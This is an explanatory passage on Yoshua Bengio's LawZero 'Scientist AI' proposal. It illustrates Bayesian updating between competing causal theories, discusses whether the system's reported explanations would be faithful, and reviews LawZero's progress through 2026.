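For the box of lamps, the theories could be "X controls Y" and "Y controls X". Both fit the records equally well, so each gets 50%. If somebody switches X on by hand, the probability that Y is on is 90% under the first theory and 50% under the second, so the combined estimate is 70%. If somebody tries this once and Y is on, the probability that X controls Y rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and the estimate for the next trial rises to about 76%. The system could report the theories along with its answer, which would explain both the prediction and the remaining uncertainty.

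Such an explanation would be faithful only if the system calculated its answers from the theories it reported. Any large subject has too many theories to list, so Bengio plans to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities. An error in those networks could be as hard to trace as an error in any other neural network. The plan also gives little support to the view that machine learning is a dead end, because Scientist AI would be a learned system. However, it would have no goals of its own, so it would probably not be autonomous enough to count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter.

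LawZero has so far published more theory than results. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported its launch in June 2025. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a predictor that would be honest and pursue no goals. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate "core components" of Scientist AI at scale. That wording suggests that a complete system was still some way off. Until one exists, nobody can test whether it explains its answers faithfully or how wide a range of problems it can handle.
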